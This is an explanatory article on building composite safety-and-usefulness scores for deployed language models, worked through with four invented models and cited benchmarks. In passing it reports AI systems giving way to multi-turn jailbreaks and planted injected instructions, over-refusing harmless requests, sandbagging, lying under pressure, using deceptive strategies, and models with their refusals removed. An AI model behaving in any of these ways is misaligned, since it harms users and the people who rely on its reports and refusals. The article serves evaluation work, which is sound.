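# Scoring deployed language models on safety and usefulness without reducing them to one rank

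## What a composite score is, and the example used throughout

A composite score is a single number that combines several measurements of one thing under a stated rule. Statisticians build such scores for countries and hospitals, and evaluators build them for language models. They do so because no single test covers everything that matters about a model. A model that refuses every dangerous request may also refuse to answer a nurse's question about overdoses, and a model that finishes most of its tasks may also follow an instruction that a stranger planted in a web page.

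The evaluation tests a deployed model, which is a language model as users reach it, in a stated version, with its system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation), filters and tools. The same underlying model with a different filter is a different deployed model and may score differently. A component is one measured quantity that enters the composite, such as the share of harmful requests that a model handles safely. A pillar is a group of components that the evaluator averages together. The two pillars used here are safety and usefulness.

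### A familiar case

Probably the best-known composite outside AI is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes for 193 countries and territories. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) explain the calculation. The index has four components in three pillars: health (life expectancy), education (expected and average years of schooling) and standard of living (income per head). UNDP puts each component on a scale from 0 to 1 between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum. Life expectancy runs from 20 to 85 years, so Benin's 60.8 years in 2023 became (60.8 − 20) / (85 − 20) = 0.628. The same method gave Benin 0.396 for education and, on a logarithmic scale, 0.550 for income. UNDP then multiplied the three figures and took the cube root, which gave Benin an HDI of 0.515.

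A composite score is attractive because it summarizes several measures in one number. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) could report in one line that the global index rose by just 0.001 in 2025, against about 0.005 a year before 2020. With only separate tables of lifespans, school years and incomes, readers would have had to work that out themselves.

Not everyone thinks the convenience of a single score justifies its drawbacks. The standard manual, the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 2008), describes two schools. The "aggregators" hold that a single summary figure can capture something real and that it attracts the attention of the press and so of policymakers. The "non-aggregators" would stop once they had a good set of separate indicators, because they regard the weights in any total as arbitrary. The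 handbook does not try to settle the dispute, but warns that a composite "may disguise serious failings in some dimensions" if its makers do not show how they built it. Its running example is the Technology Achievement Index, an older United Nations composite of eight indicators. Finland scored 74 out of 100 overall and Japan 70, but on patents alone Finland scored 19 and Japan 100, so a reader who saw only the totals might well have taken Finland for the more inventive country.

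The non-aggregators' objection has some force for language models. Gross domestic product also sums unlike things, but it weights goods and services by their relative prices, a practice supported by decades of economic theory. No market sets relative prices for a resisted attack and an unanswered medical question, so whoever combines them in one score has to choose the weights.

### The order of construction

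Because building a composite involves many such decisions, it helps to make them in a fixed order. The OECD handbook recommends an "ideal sequence", whose main steps are as follows.

1. Define the concept. The builder says what the score is meant to measure and which groups of components belong to it, and ideally starts from what is worth measuring, whatever data happen to be at hand.
2. Select the components. Each one should be relevant to the concept and measurable for every candidate. Where the quantity of real interest is out of reach, a substitute has to do: a fixed set of test tasks, for instance, stands in for the work that users actually bring to a model.
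3. Normalise, which means converting components in different units or ranges to one scale, as UNDP does with years and dollars.
4. Weight the components, that is, decide how much each one counts.
5. Aggregate. The builder picks the formula that turns the weighted components into one number, and with it settles how far a strong result on one component may make up for a weak result on another.
6. Test robustness, by repeating the calculation with other defensible choices and watching how far the scores and ranks move.
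7. Present the result, in a table or chart that lets readers see what the builder found. The handbook treats this as a real step, since the form of presentation can influence how people interpret the numbers.

The handbook has ten steps. It combines weighting and aggregation into one step and includes four that are missing from this list: filling gaps in the data, studying how the components vary together before combining them, tracing the finished composite back to the components that drive it, and comparing the composite with other measures of related things. Model testing also leaves gaps in the data. For example, a deployed model that cannot open web pages cannot take a test of attacks hidden in web pages, and an evaluator who gave it a zero or a hundred would be inventing a result.

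The order of the steps is not strict, because a choice at one step can change what makes sense at another. The handbook therefore asks builders to check that their choices fit together. It also recommends some "backward thinking" when the data fit the framework badly. The builder should then ask what concept the available indicators would measure well, and whether that concept is useful. Following the steps faithfully does not guarantee a good score. The handbook compares a composite to a mathematical model, whose construction depends more on the modeller's craft than on universally accepted rules, and which is justified by its fitness for purpose. A builder who cannot say what the score is for therefore cannot defend the choices made in steps two to seven.

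### Score, rank and profile

People who read a finished index often confuse scores, ranks and profiles. *Estonia holds steady in UN human development rankings*, a report by the Estonian public broadcaster's ERR News, gives all three for one country. A score is a quantity on a scale, such as Estonia's Human Development Index (HDI) of 0.904 for 2025. A rank is a position among those tested, such as Estonia's 37th place. A profile is a set of separate figures shown side by side, which for Estonia are a life expectancy of 79.5 years, 15.3 expected and 13.6 average years of schooling, and an income per head of $41,653.

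Reducing a profile to a score hides which components produced the number, so very different candidates can get similar scores. Ranking the candidates by score then also removes the size of the differences between them, so a small gap and a large one both count as one place.

UNDP's tables contain examples of both losses. In the *HDR25 Statistical Annex HDI Table* (2025), Brunei Darussalam and Kazakhstan share a score of 0.837 and the 60th rank. Brunei's income per head was $75,827 and Kazakhstan's $30,989, while adults in Kazakhstan had on average 12.5 years of schooling against 9.3 in Brunei. A government that wanted to learn from one of them would need to know which had the higher income and which had more schooling, and it can't find that out from the score or the rank. Ranks also hide the distances between scores. In the 2026 edition, as listed in Gazeta News' *ONU* (2026), Switzerland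 is third with 0.971, Hong Kong fourth with 0.970 and Denmark fifth with 0.964. The gap between third and fourth is 0.001, and the gap between fourth and fifth is 0.006.

A rank also depends on what else is on the list. If Iceland, which came first, left the index, Norway would take first place even if its life expectancy and incomes hadn't changed. Similarly, a language model's rank can change whenever a company releases or withdraws another model.

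Scores can also mislead readers who compare them over time. According to Rediff's *India Breaks Into High Human Development League For First Time* (2026), India's index rose from 0.699 in 2024 to 0.700 in 2025. That moved the country across UNDP's threshold for "high" human development, while its rank stayed at 127th. A reader comparing the new report with the previous one would have seen a larger rise, from 0.685 and 130th place. But the 0.685 was the previous edition's figure for 2023, and Outlook India's *India Crosses High Human Development Threshold* (2026) explains that UNDP revises the whole series with each report. The revised figure for 2023 is 0.692, so 0.007 of the apparent gain of 0.015, nearly half, came from the revision. Scores are comparable only if they come from the same edition of the data and the same formula, so evaluators who replace their test questions or formula cannot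 directly compare new scores with old ones.

### Four invented models

The rest of the argument uses an example small enough to recalculate by hand. The four deployed models below and their results are invented, and the models resemble no real product. The numbers serve only to show how each choice in constructing a composite score changes the models' order.

An imaginary evaluator has tested each model on four components. The safety pillar consists of the share of 400 harmful requests that the model handled safely and the share of 200 injected instructions that it resisted. An injected instruction is a command that an outsider hides in a document or web page that the model reads while working for someone else. The usefulness pillar consists of the share of 250 harmless but sensitive requests that the model answered and the share of 500 ordinary tasks that it completed. A low share of answered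 sensitive requests is a sign of over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests because they look dangerous.

All results are percentages, rounded to the nearest whole number. The evaluator defined the components so that higher is always better. If the third component had been the share of sensitive requests refused, a higher figure would have been worse, and adding it to the others would have raised the composite scores of models that refused more.

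| Model | Harmful requests handled safely (400 items) | Injected instructions resisted (200) | Harmless but sensitive requests answered (250) | Tasks completed (500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| B | 88 | 82 | 86 | 78 |
| C | 99 | 94 | 52 | 85 |
| D | 68 | 60 | 95 | 93 |

Each row is a model's profile. Model C lets almost nothing harmful through, but it leaves nearly half of the harmless sensitive requests unanswered. Model D answers and completes nearly everything, but mishandles about a third of the harmful requests and follows two in five injected instructions. A and B fall between C and D. A is closer to C, and B has the most even scores of the four.

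The simplest composite is the plain average of the four components. For A that is (96 + 90 + 70 + 80) / 4 = 84.0. The pillar averages use two components each, so A scores (96 + 90) / 2 = 93 for safety and (70 + 80) / 2 = 75 for usefulness.

| Model | Safety pillar | Usefulness pillar | Plain average | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93 | 75 | 84.0 | 1 |
| B | 85 | 82 | 83.5 | 2 |
| C | 96.5 | 68.5 | 82.5 | 3 |
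| D | 64 | 94 | 79.0 | 4 |

Each pillar has two components, so averaging the two pillars gives the same total as averaging the four components. If one pillar had three components and the other had two, the two averages would generally differ.

Model A has the highest composite score, but the first table shows that it leads on neither pillar and on none of the four components. C leads on both safety tests and D on both usefulness tests. A trails C on three of the four components, by 3, 4 and 5 points, and has the higher total only because it scores 18 points better on the fourth, the sensitive requests. A's total is half a point above B's on a 100-point scale.

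A model can reasonably come first overall without coming first on any component, as a decathlete can win without winning an event, so these results don't show that the average is wrong. But decathletes accept a scoring table before they compete, while the four models have only an average chosen for convenience. Calling A the best model rests on four assumptions that need to be justified: that these four components are the right ones, that a point on one is worth a point on any other, that A's ease with ordinary requests can offset its mishandling of harmful ones, and that a different set of test questions would not have reversed its half-point lead.

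## What to count as safety and what to count as usefulness

The evaluator has to decide what "safety" and "usefulness" cover before judging whether the four components are right. The easiest way to start is by deciding what each term must leave out.

Safety here means how reliably a deployed model avoids contributing to harm when a user's request or text from a third party could lead it to do so. Usefulness means how reliably it does the legitimate work people ask of it. A model therefore earns no safety credit for refusals that protect nobody, or for being too incompetent to do damage. It also earns no usefulness credit for carrying out a harmful request well, or for giving a wrong answer that pleases the user. These exclusions are hard to build into a test.

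### Refusal, weakness and error

Suppose a fifth candidate is a program that answers every message with an apology. It handles all 400 harmful requests safely and follows none of the 200 injected instructions, so its safety pillar is 100, above model C's 96.5. It scores 0 on both usefulness components, so readers can see the problem in its plain average of 50, but anyone who quotes the safety pillar alone will name it the safest of the five. Adding more harmful prompts wouldn't lower its safety score. The evaluator needs to test harmless prompts that look dangerous and publish that result wherever the safety figure appears.

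A different problem is that a model can seem safe because it is weak. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, illustrates this with two OpenAI models. GPT-5 is far more capable than GPT-2, an early model from 2019, yet a safety evaluator might judge GPT-5 less safe because it could help someone design a weapon and GPT-2 could not.

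GPT-2 is safer in the sense that it can give an attacker less real help, which a government worried about weapons may want to measure. A buyer usually wants to know whether a model withholds harmful help it is able to give, since the next version may well be more capable and behave the same way. The safety pillar here is meant for the buyer, so the grader should mark what the model tried to do. Counting only usable harmful output would give models better safety scores for being incompetent. A garbled attempt at bomb-making instructions therefore counts as a failure, and a refusal or a safe redirection counts as a success.

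Factual errors are hard to classify because they bear on both safety and usefulness. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked as high-risk each wrong option that could plausibly lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement if a doctor acted on it. Given only the question and the options, the models got 73.5% right on average, and 12.0% of all answers were high-risk errors. Because every high-risk error is also a wrong answer, an evaluator who counts accuracy toward usefulness and high-risk errors toward safety penalizes the same mistake twice.

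Scoring safety by the share of wrong answers that were dangerous can hide a large drop in dangerous errors. For those 34 models, the share was 45% (12.0 out of 26.5). When the researchers supplied a clinician's explanation that supported the correct answer, wrong answers fell to 5.9% and dangerous ones to 2.6%. Patients would have faced about a fifth as many dangerous errors, but the share was still 44%. It's better to count each wrong answer once, so that the original 26.5% splits into 12.0 points under safety and 14.5 under usefulness. An evaluator may also deduct twice on purpose, because a dangerous error is both harmful and useless, but should then say so.

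### Over-refusal

A refusal looks much the same in a log whether the request was dangerous or harmless, so detecting over-refusal depends on the choice of prompts. The best-known method comes from XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023. It contains 250 safe prompts that a model should answer and 200 unsafe prompts that resemble them. One safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. Its unsafe counterparts use the same verb about people. A model that reacts only to the word "kill" will refuse both kinds of prompt or answer both, because it needs the rest of the sentence to tell them apart.

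Real models differ on this. In *DeepSight*, a safety-testing toolkit from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often models refused harmless and harmful requests. Doubao-Seed-1.6-flash answered every harmless request but refused only 36% of the harmful ones, which makes it a more extreme version of the invented model D. InternLM3-8B refused 81% of the harmful requests but answered fewer of the harmless ones than other models.

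Over-refusal could go in either the safety or the usefulness pillar. The main reason to put it under usefulness is that this makes the safety score easier to interpret. If the harmless but sensitive requests in the example moved to the safety pillar, model D's safety score would rise from 64 to 74.3 because D answers so many of them, even though D would still follow two in five injected instructions. A hospital worried about injected instructions would learn less from the new score than from the old one.

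One reason to count needless refusals under safety is that refusing can itself do harm, as with the nurse's question about overdoses. Another is that telling dangerous requests from harmless ones is arguably a single skill, which a test of harmful requests alone can't detect. Youden's index, a simple measure from medical statistics, can be used to score this skill. It adds the percentage of harmful requests handled safely to the percentage of sensitive requests answered and subtracts 100. The apology program gets 100 + 0 − 100 = 0, and so does a program that complies with everything. Model B scores highest at 74, followed by A at 66, D at 63 and C at 51. However, the index treats a mishandled harmful request and an unanswered harmless one as equally bad, and many evaluators would reject that weighting.

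Some evaluators leave out over-refusal. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, tested four consumer chatbots at McGill University and measured only harmful answers. They argue that competition corrects over-refusal because users leave for rival products, whereas a company rarely loses a customer when its chatbot harms someone. That is a fair reason for a regulator to look first at harm. But the audit did not test this argument, which weakens once people start buying by safety rank, because a high rank could win back the customers that over-refusal drives away. The omission also affects how to read one of the audit's results. Meta AI was one of the most resistant products because a filter blocks suspicious exchanges before the model can answer. The researchers call this approach blunt, and their published rates do not show how many harmless conversations the filter stops.

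The ranking can change depending on whether over-refusal counts as a safety or a usefulness measure. In the table below, each pillar always makes up half of the composite, and the only difference is which pillar includes the sensitive requests.

| Model | Over-refusal under usefulness | Rank | Over-refusal under safety | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84.0 | 1 | 82.7 | 3 |
| B | 83.5 | 2 | 81.7 | 4 |
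| C | 82.5 | 3 | 83.3 | 2 |
| D | 79.0 | 4 | 83.7 | 1 |

Moving over-refusal from usefulness to safety takes model D from last place to first, although no test result has changed. Task completion is then the only measure left in the usefulness pillar, so it decides half of the total, and D completes the most tasks. The rest of the example keeps over-refusal under usefulness so that the safety pillar measures only harm.

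### Model, product or company

When people talk about the safety of "ChatGPT" or "Google", they may mean a trained model, the product built around it, or the company that sells it. An evaluator can score any of these, but a result for one is weak evidence about the others.

Steel and colleagues show how much a model and a product can differ. They ran 420 multi-turn attacks on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI, and in 145 of them (35%) the chatbot ended up producing the harmful content in full. Where they could, they attacked each product both through its consumer app and through its API, the interface that lets other programs use a model with few added protections. Attacks on Gemini succeeded 62% of the time through the API and 67% in the app, so the app's extra layers seem to have added no protection. The success rate was 2% for Anthropic's Haiku model through the API and 5% for the Meta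 AI app, which had no public API to compare.

ChatGPT's figures were 62% through the API and 38% in the app. The researchers could not separate the effect of the app's safeguards from the effect of the model, because the API test used GPT-5.3-chat, while the app mostly served a smaller model, GPT-5.3-mini, and sometimes the flagship GPT-5.5. The language of the attack also mattered. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave way in 77% of the English runs and 47% of the French ones.

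The clinical study varied the product around each model more systematically. Wind and colleagues ran every model under six conditions, some with the question alone and others with reference material. When a standard retrieval system fetched one set of passages from a radiology reference site, average accuracy rose from 73.5% to 76.0% and high-risk errors fell from 12.0% to 9.6%. A more elaborate system that searched and reasoned in several steps was more accurate than the standard one, at 78.1%, but made more high-risk errors, at 10.3%. A clinic's choice between the two systems would depend on whether it looked at accuracy or high-risk errors.

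In the same study, the condition explained 45% of the variation in high-risk errors and the model family only 8%. These figures support putting the product first less strongly than they seem to. In two of the six conditions, the models received notes written by a clinician who already knew the correct answer. No real product can offer such notes, and they widen the differences between conditions. "Family" also groups models as different in size as the smallest and largest Qwen, so the differences between individual models fall mostly into the remaining 47%. The study does show that a model's test result without reference material can't stand in for its result with it. Some protections, such as a link that lets a reader check the source of an answer, lie outside the model, so a test of the model alone can't measure them.

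A company's grade measures a model's behaviour even less directly. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, seven outside experts grade nine firms on 37 indicators. Only four indicators are benchmark results for models. The others cover matters such as whistleblower protection, outside testing before release, military use and positions on regulation. In the summer edition, Anthropic came top with a C+ and Mistral came last with an F.

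These are reasonable things to grade, since a firm's habits affect models it has not yet built. They can also rank firms in the opposite order from the model tests. In the domain covering the four benchmarks as well as privacy, incidents and military use, the Chinese firms Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a C− and Meta a D−. But Meta finished ahead of both overall, in fourth place with a D+, largely because it had published more about its risk assessments and safety framework. The trade site eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades don't certify how safely individual models perform in production.

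Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports a different complaint from Mistral, which argued that the index penalises its approach to releasing models. The firm publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that customers can run and adapt the models and add their own safety controls. This is a weak defence of the firm's governance, because it could publish both the weights and a safety framework. But the point is right about testing, because an openly released model can become many deployed models with different filters, and no single score covers them all.

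The composite here scores a deployed model, so each score needs a record of what the evaluator tested:

- the exact version, or for an app the version that the provider served in each session, with the dates of testing
- the route (app or API), the type of account and the language
- the system prompt
- the tools, including the sources that they search
- the filters on what goes in and what comes out

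The provider of a consumer app may not reveal the system prompt or the filters. The evaluator should then record them as "unknown" and include the test date in the product's name, because the provider can change the prompt or the filters overnight.

### Whether safety components measure one thing

After choosing what to score, the evaluator has to decide how many safety tests to include. A few would be enough if all the tests reflect one underlying trait, but if they reflect several, averaging the results may lose more information than it keeps.

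Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, found evidence that a single trait underlies most of the behaviours they tested. They put 24 models through 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including honesty, resistance to manipulation and acceptance of human correction, and had another model grade each response from 1 to 5. They then used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying traits behind many correlated measurements. Correlations between pairs of behaviours averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean that two behaviours rise and fall together perfectly, and 95% of the correlations were positive. A single factor accounted for 60.2% of the variation and the next for only 7.8%. Petrova and Burden compare this factor to the general factor that psychologists find in human intelligence tests. Only self-preservation did not fit, as it had a slightly negative relationship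 with the other behaviours.

Zhang and colleagues tested 14 models on nine kinds of risk and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that strength on one dimension does not carry over to another. Kimi-K2-Thinking had the highest average score, 74.9%, but tied for the lowest score on resisting manipulation, 1.1%. DeepSeek-R1 ranked first on sandbagging, which covers whether a model hides its abilities during a test, and last on two other dimensions. They also report that no model ranked first on more than two dimensions. This is true only if ties are excluded, since GPT-4o is first or tied for first on four of the nine. Even with ties counted, no model leads on all nine.

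A common factor could exist even if no model leads overall. Students' marks in different subjects tend to correlate, for example, yet the best mathematician is seldom the best linguist. The correlations between dimensions are a better test. Calculated from the scores that Zhang and colleagues published, they average about 0.06 across all pairs of the nine dimensions, compared with 0.54 in the other study. This suggests that the nine dimensions have very little in common.

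Several things could explain such a large difference. Petrova and Burden used one style of scenario and one grader, so if the grader favoured a certain tone, scores for all 37 behaviours would rise or fall together. DeepSight draws on separate benchmarks with different methods. Petrova and Burden also concede that 24 models are too few to establish the structure of 37 behaviours, and that developers may simply train for many goals at once. DeepSight covers only 14 models, and nearly all of them score close to the maximum on two of its nine dimensions, which leaves little variation to correlate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites recent experiments in which training for one goal, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made models worse on others. That is compatible with positive correlations across models, because careful developers may do better than careless ones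 on everything while each still has to give up some privacy for some fairness. The common factor is probably real for behaviours tested in a similar way, but it would be rash to assume that it extends to every risk.

Averaging correlated components can count one trait twice. Suppose the evaluator adds a second test of harmful requests to the example, and it gives the same scores as the first (96, 88, 99 and 68). The plain average of the five components is then 86.4 for A, 84.4 for B, 85.8 for C and 76.8 for D. C has overtaken B, even though the evaluator learned nothing new about either model.

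Averaging within each pillar first reduces the problem. With three components in the safety pillar and two in the usefulness pillar, the totals are 84.5, 84.0, 82.9 and 79.7, which restores the original order. The problem remains within the safety pillar, where harmful requests now count twice as much as injected instructions.

The two original safety components in the example are highly correlated. Each model's rate of resisting injected instructions is 5 to 8 points lower than its rate of handling harmful requests safely. Four models are too few to tell whether the evaluator should drop one component. Harmful requests also come from users while injected instructions come from outsiders, so a new filter could stop one and miss the other. When components overlap but guard against different harms, it is safer to keep both and divide one pillar's weight between them.

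### Safety tests that follow general ability

The same ability can also be counted under both pillars. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues showed that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with models' general capability, so a developer could present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety, which they called "safetywashing". TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite popular misconceptions, was one of the benchmarks that tracked capability closely. A model that knows more will fall for fewer of these misconceptions. If such a test is in the safety pillar, a capable model gets credit for the same knowledge under both safety and usefulness.

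That work covered an older generation of models, and later results are mixed. Petrova and Burden compared their general factor with an independent capability index for 19 models and found a correlation of 0.72, so the two share about half their variation (0.72² = 0.52). They also cite MASK, a newer test of whether models lie under pressure, whose makers found no link between honesty and capability. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, have much higher capability scores than other models but roughly the same safety scores.

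A safety test whose scores correlate with capability may still measure safety. The richest developers can afford both more computing power and more safety training, and that alone would make capability and safety scores rise together. But the evaluator then has to show that the test can distinguish between models of equal capability.

### An admission test for components

*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case of a Norwegian public agency that must choose between models when nobody has built a safety benchmark for its language and sector. In the paper's method, one model, the auditor, questions the candidate, and another, the judge, grades the conversation. The resulting measure must meet three requirements before anyone compares candidates.

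1. Responsiveness: it separates two versions of a model that match in ability and differ in safety. The researchers compared ordinary models with "abliterated" copies, which have lost the tendency to refuse and little else.
2. Target sensitivity: the scores depend more on the candidate than on the choice of auditor or judge.
3. Reproducibility: repeated runs give nearly the same score.

Their own tool, SimpleAudit, passed. They measured separation as the chance that a random run of the ordinary model scores better than a random run of its altered copy. The values ranged from 0.89 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. The candidate affected the scores about twice as much as the auditor or the judge did. On a 100-point scale, a single run of an ordinary model typically differed from its ten-run score by 8.3 points, and an average of nine runs differed by 0.9 points, so one run would not have been enough.

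Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, grades conversations on 38 dimensions. One of them, "unprompted bizarre behaviour", failed as a measure of safety even though its scores were stable over repeated runs and depended mostly on the candidate. It separated ordinary from altered models with a value of 0.83 for the smallest model but only 0.39 and 0.54 for the two larger ones, so it responded to the model's size and hardly at all to its safety. A second dimension, "admirable", failed the requirement of target sensitivity because its scores depended at least as much on the judge as on the candidate.

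The contrast has to suit the component. Petri's over-refusal dimension barely changed between ordinary and altered models, perhaps because the eight scenarios included few harmless requests for the models to refuse. To check the sensitive requests in the example, an evaluator could run the same model with and without a system prompt to avoid any mention of drugs or weapons. If the share of answered requests doesn't drop with the prompt, the component isn't measuring over-refusal.

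A component can meet all three requirements and still cause problems in a composite. The harmful-requests test would probably pass, but the apology program scores 100 on it, so the test still needs to be paired with the harmless-requests test. The requirements also don't screen out duplicates. Several of Petri's dimensions passed, including "concerning" and "needs attention", which sound alike and responded to the same contrast. Of the 38 dimensions, 24 showed little or no useful difference between the models, and four underlying components accounted for 80% of the variation in the other 14. An evaluator building a composite should therefore also check whether a new component adds information about the candidates that the existing ones don't. Gautam and colleagues don't claim that passing proves a measure is relevant to real use in a given agency, and they leave that judgment to people who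 know the work.

### Two indexes kept apart

The Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, avoids some of these problems by never combining the two pillars. Its dashboard, as described at launch in its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, has separate leaderboards for text, vision and risk. The text and vision indexes each average five capability benchmarks. The Risk Index averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. At the launch in December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led on both text and vision but came ninth on risk. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 averaged second place on the two capability indexes and had the best risk score, 33.6. Readers could see that the most capable model was not the safest without having to accept a judgment about how much capability makes up for how much risk.

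The Risk Index is still a composite, and its six tests cover quite different things:

- willingness to answer virology questions that could serve a weapon-maker
- vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules
- overconfidence on hard academic questions
- lying under pressure
- deceptive and exploitative strategies in text-based scenarios
- harmful actions in text adventure games

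The overconfidence test measures factual reliability, which another evaluator might well have counted as usefulness. None of the six tests measures over-refusal. The capability indexes seem unlikely to catch it either, because they cover areas such as coding, abstract reasoning and navigation, where harmless questions that sound dangerous seldom come up. A model like C could leave half of all sensitive medical questions unanswered and probably lose very little on any of the three leaderboards.

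## Common scales and equal weights

All four components in the example are percentages, but an evaluator who averages them without normalising still assumes that one percentage point is worth the same on every test. When normalising, the evaluator either accepts that assumption or replaces it with another.

### Three ways to normalise

The OECD handbook lists nine methods of normalisation, and three of them matter most here. In each formula, x is a model's result on one component.

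- Min-max scaling: 100 × (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest), where the lowest and highest are results among the tested models. The worst model gets 0 and the best gets 100. The method assumes that the distance between the best and worst tested models is worth the same on every component. The European Commission's *10 Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators and Scoreboards* describes it as a commonly adopted choice.
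- Z-scores: (x − mean) / standard deviation, where the standard deviation is the typical distance of the models' results from their mean. The method assumes that being one standard deviation better than average is worth the same on every component. Extreme results have a larger effect on the total than they do with ranks.
- Fixed anchors: 100 × (x − floor) / (ceiling − floor), where the evaluator sets the floor and ceiling before testing anything. UNDP's 20 and 85 years of life expectancy are fixed anchors. The method assumes that getting from floor to ceiling is worth the same on every component. Raw percentages are a special case, with anchors of 0 and 100.

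In the example, C has the lowest result on the sensitive requests (52) and D has the highest (95), so min-max scaling turns A's 70 into 100 × (70 − 52) / (95 − 52) = 41.9. The table shows the average of all four components under each method.

| Model | Fixed anchors 0 and 100 | Min-max | Average z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84.0 | 58.4 | 0.07 |
| B | 83.5 | 52.1 | −0.09 |
| C | 82.5 | 61.7 | 0.15 |
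| D | 79.0 | 50.0 | −0.13 |

Every column uses equal weights, yet C leads in two columns and A in one. Most of the difference comes from task completion. The models' scores span 15 points on task completion and 43 on the sensitive requests, so min-max scaling makes one point of task completion worth nearly three points (43/15) of sensitive requests answered. Scaling turns C's 5-point lead over A on tasks into 33 points, but turns its 18-point deficit on the sensitive requests into only 42.

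Min-max scores also depend on which models are in the test. Suppose the provider of D withdraws it and the evaluator rescales the other three. C then scores 75.0, A 55.2 and B 25.0. The gap between A and B grows from 6.4 to 30.2 points, although neither model has changed. D had the lowest result on both safety tests. Without it, B has the lowest result on three of the four components and gets 0 for each. Z-scores have the same weakness, because the mean and standard deviation also change when a model leaves.

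Fixed anchors avoid this problem and keep scores comparable from one edition to the next, but someone still has to choose them. Suppose a simple script with no language model can complete 60% of the 500 tasks. An evaluator might reasonably set the floor for that component at 60, since a lower score shows no skill. A's 80 then becomes 50, and the four averages are 76.9 for C, 76.5 for A, 76.4 for D and 75.3 for B. Changing this one anchor moves C from third place to first and B from second to fourth.

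Published scores contain anchors that readers may not notice. In *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of 13 models on financial tasks that require outside tools, the overall score is the mean of nine metrics, six of which are marks from 1 to 5. The published totals match marks divided by 5, so the worst possible mark counts as 0.2 instead of 0. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 would have lowered the last-placed model's total from 0.412 to 0.290 but kept the 13 models in the same order. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), a testing platform from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, rescales the correlation between a model's privacy judgments and people's from its natural range of −1 to 1 to a range of 0 to 1. A model whose judgments are uncorrelated with people's therefore gets 0.5, which a reader could easily mistake for a middling result.

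### Units without a ceiling

Unlike percentages, some useful safety measures have no natural limits. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures the strength of a model's safeguards by the dollar cost of finding a reusable attack that defeats them on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For the four models the nonprofit tested, the cost ranged from $58 to more than an estimated $14,000. The $14,000 figure is a lower bound because the testers found no such attack on the two strongest models.

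Min-max scaling works badly for the dollar cost of breaking a model. If the lowest cost is $58 and the highest is $14,000, a model that costs $300 to break scores only 1.7 out of 100. A logarithmic scale, like the one UNDP uses for income, treats each tenfold increase as an equal step and gives the same model 30. The better choice depends on how the evaluator thinks attackers respond to cost. If $300 would deter many attackers whom $58 would not, the logarithmic scale is more accurate.

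Both scales still depend on the unknown cost of breaking the strongest model. If that cost were $140,000, the $300 model would drop from 30 to 21 on the logarithmic scale, even though the model itself had not changed. The evaluator can avoid this by setting anchors in advance, say $10 and $10,000, and giving 100 to every model above the upper anchor. The $58 model then scores 25 and the $300 model 49, whatever the strongest model's true cost. This assumes that protection beyond $10,000 adds nothing, which may be acceptable for a consumer chatbot but is probably wrong for a model that could help a well-funded group.

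### Nominal and effective weight

The nominal weight of a component is the weight written in the formula. Its effective weight is how much it moves the composite or the ranking, given how widely the models differ on it. Multiplying the nominal weight by the gap between the best and worst results gives a rough estimate of the effective weight. In the example's plain average, every component has a nominal weight of 1/4. Results on the sensitive requests span 43 points, so that component can separate two models by up to 43/4 = 10.8 points. Task completion spans 15 points and can separate them by only 15/4 = 3.8.

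Min-max scaling removes that difference by giving every component the same range, so each can separate two models by up to 25 points. But this makes a point on one test count for more than a point on another. An evaluator can give every point equal value or every component equal influence, but can do both only if the models' scores span the same range on every test.

A test's effective weight shrinks as models improve. A test is saturated when nearly all current models score close to the maximum, so their scores barely differ. HELM Safety, a leaderboard from Stanford, combines five sets of test questions, and Stanford's AIMS lab now marks at least two of them as saturated. One, described in AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests*, has 100 blunt requests about severe harms such as self-harm and violence. The other, described in AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team*, has 995 prompts from people who were trying to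 make a model misbehave. If the five sets were averaged equally, these two would have 40% of the nominal weight but very little effective weight, so the other three would largely determine how the models rank.

A test that barely separates the models isn't necessarily at fault. If every model passes, the test gives a buyer no reason to prefer one of them. Using min-max scaling to spread out the scores would be a mistake. Suppose the models answer between 98 and 100 of the 100 blunt requests safely. Min-max scaling would stretch that difference of two answers over the whole 100-point scale, so one lucky answer would be worth 50 points. The OECD handbook warns of this effect for any indicator whose values lie within a narrow interval.

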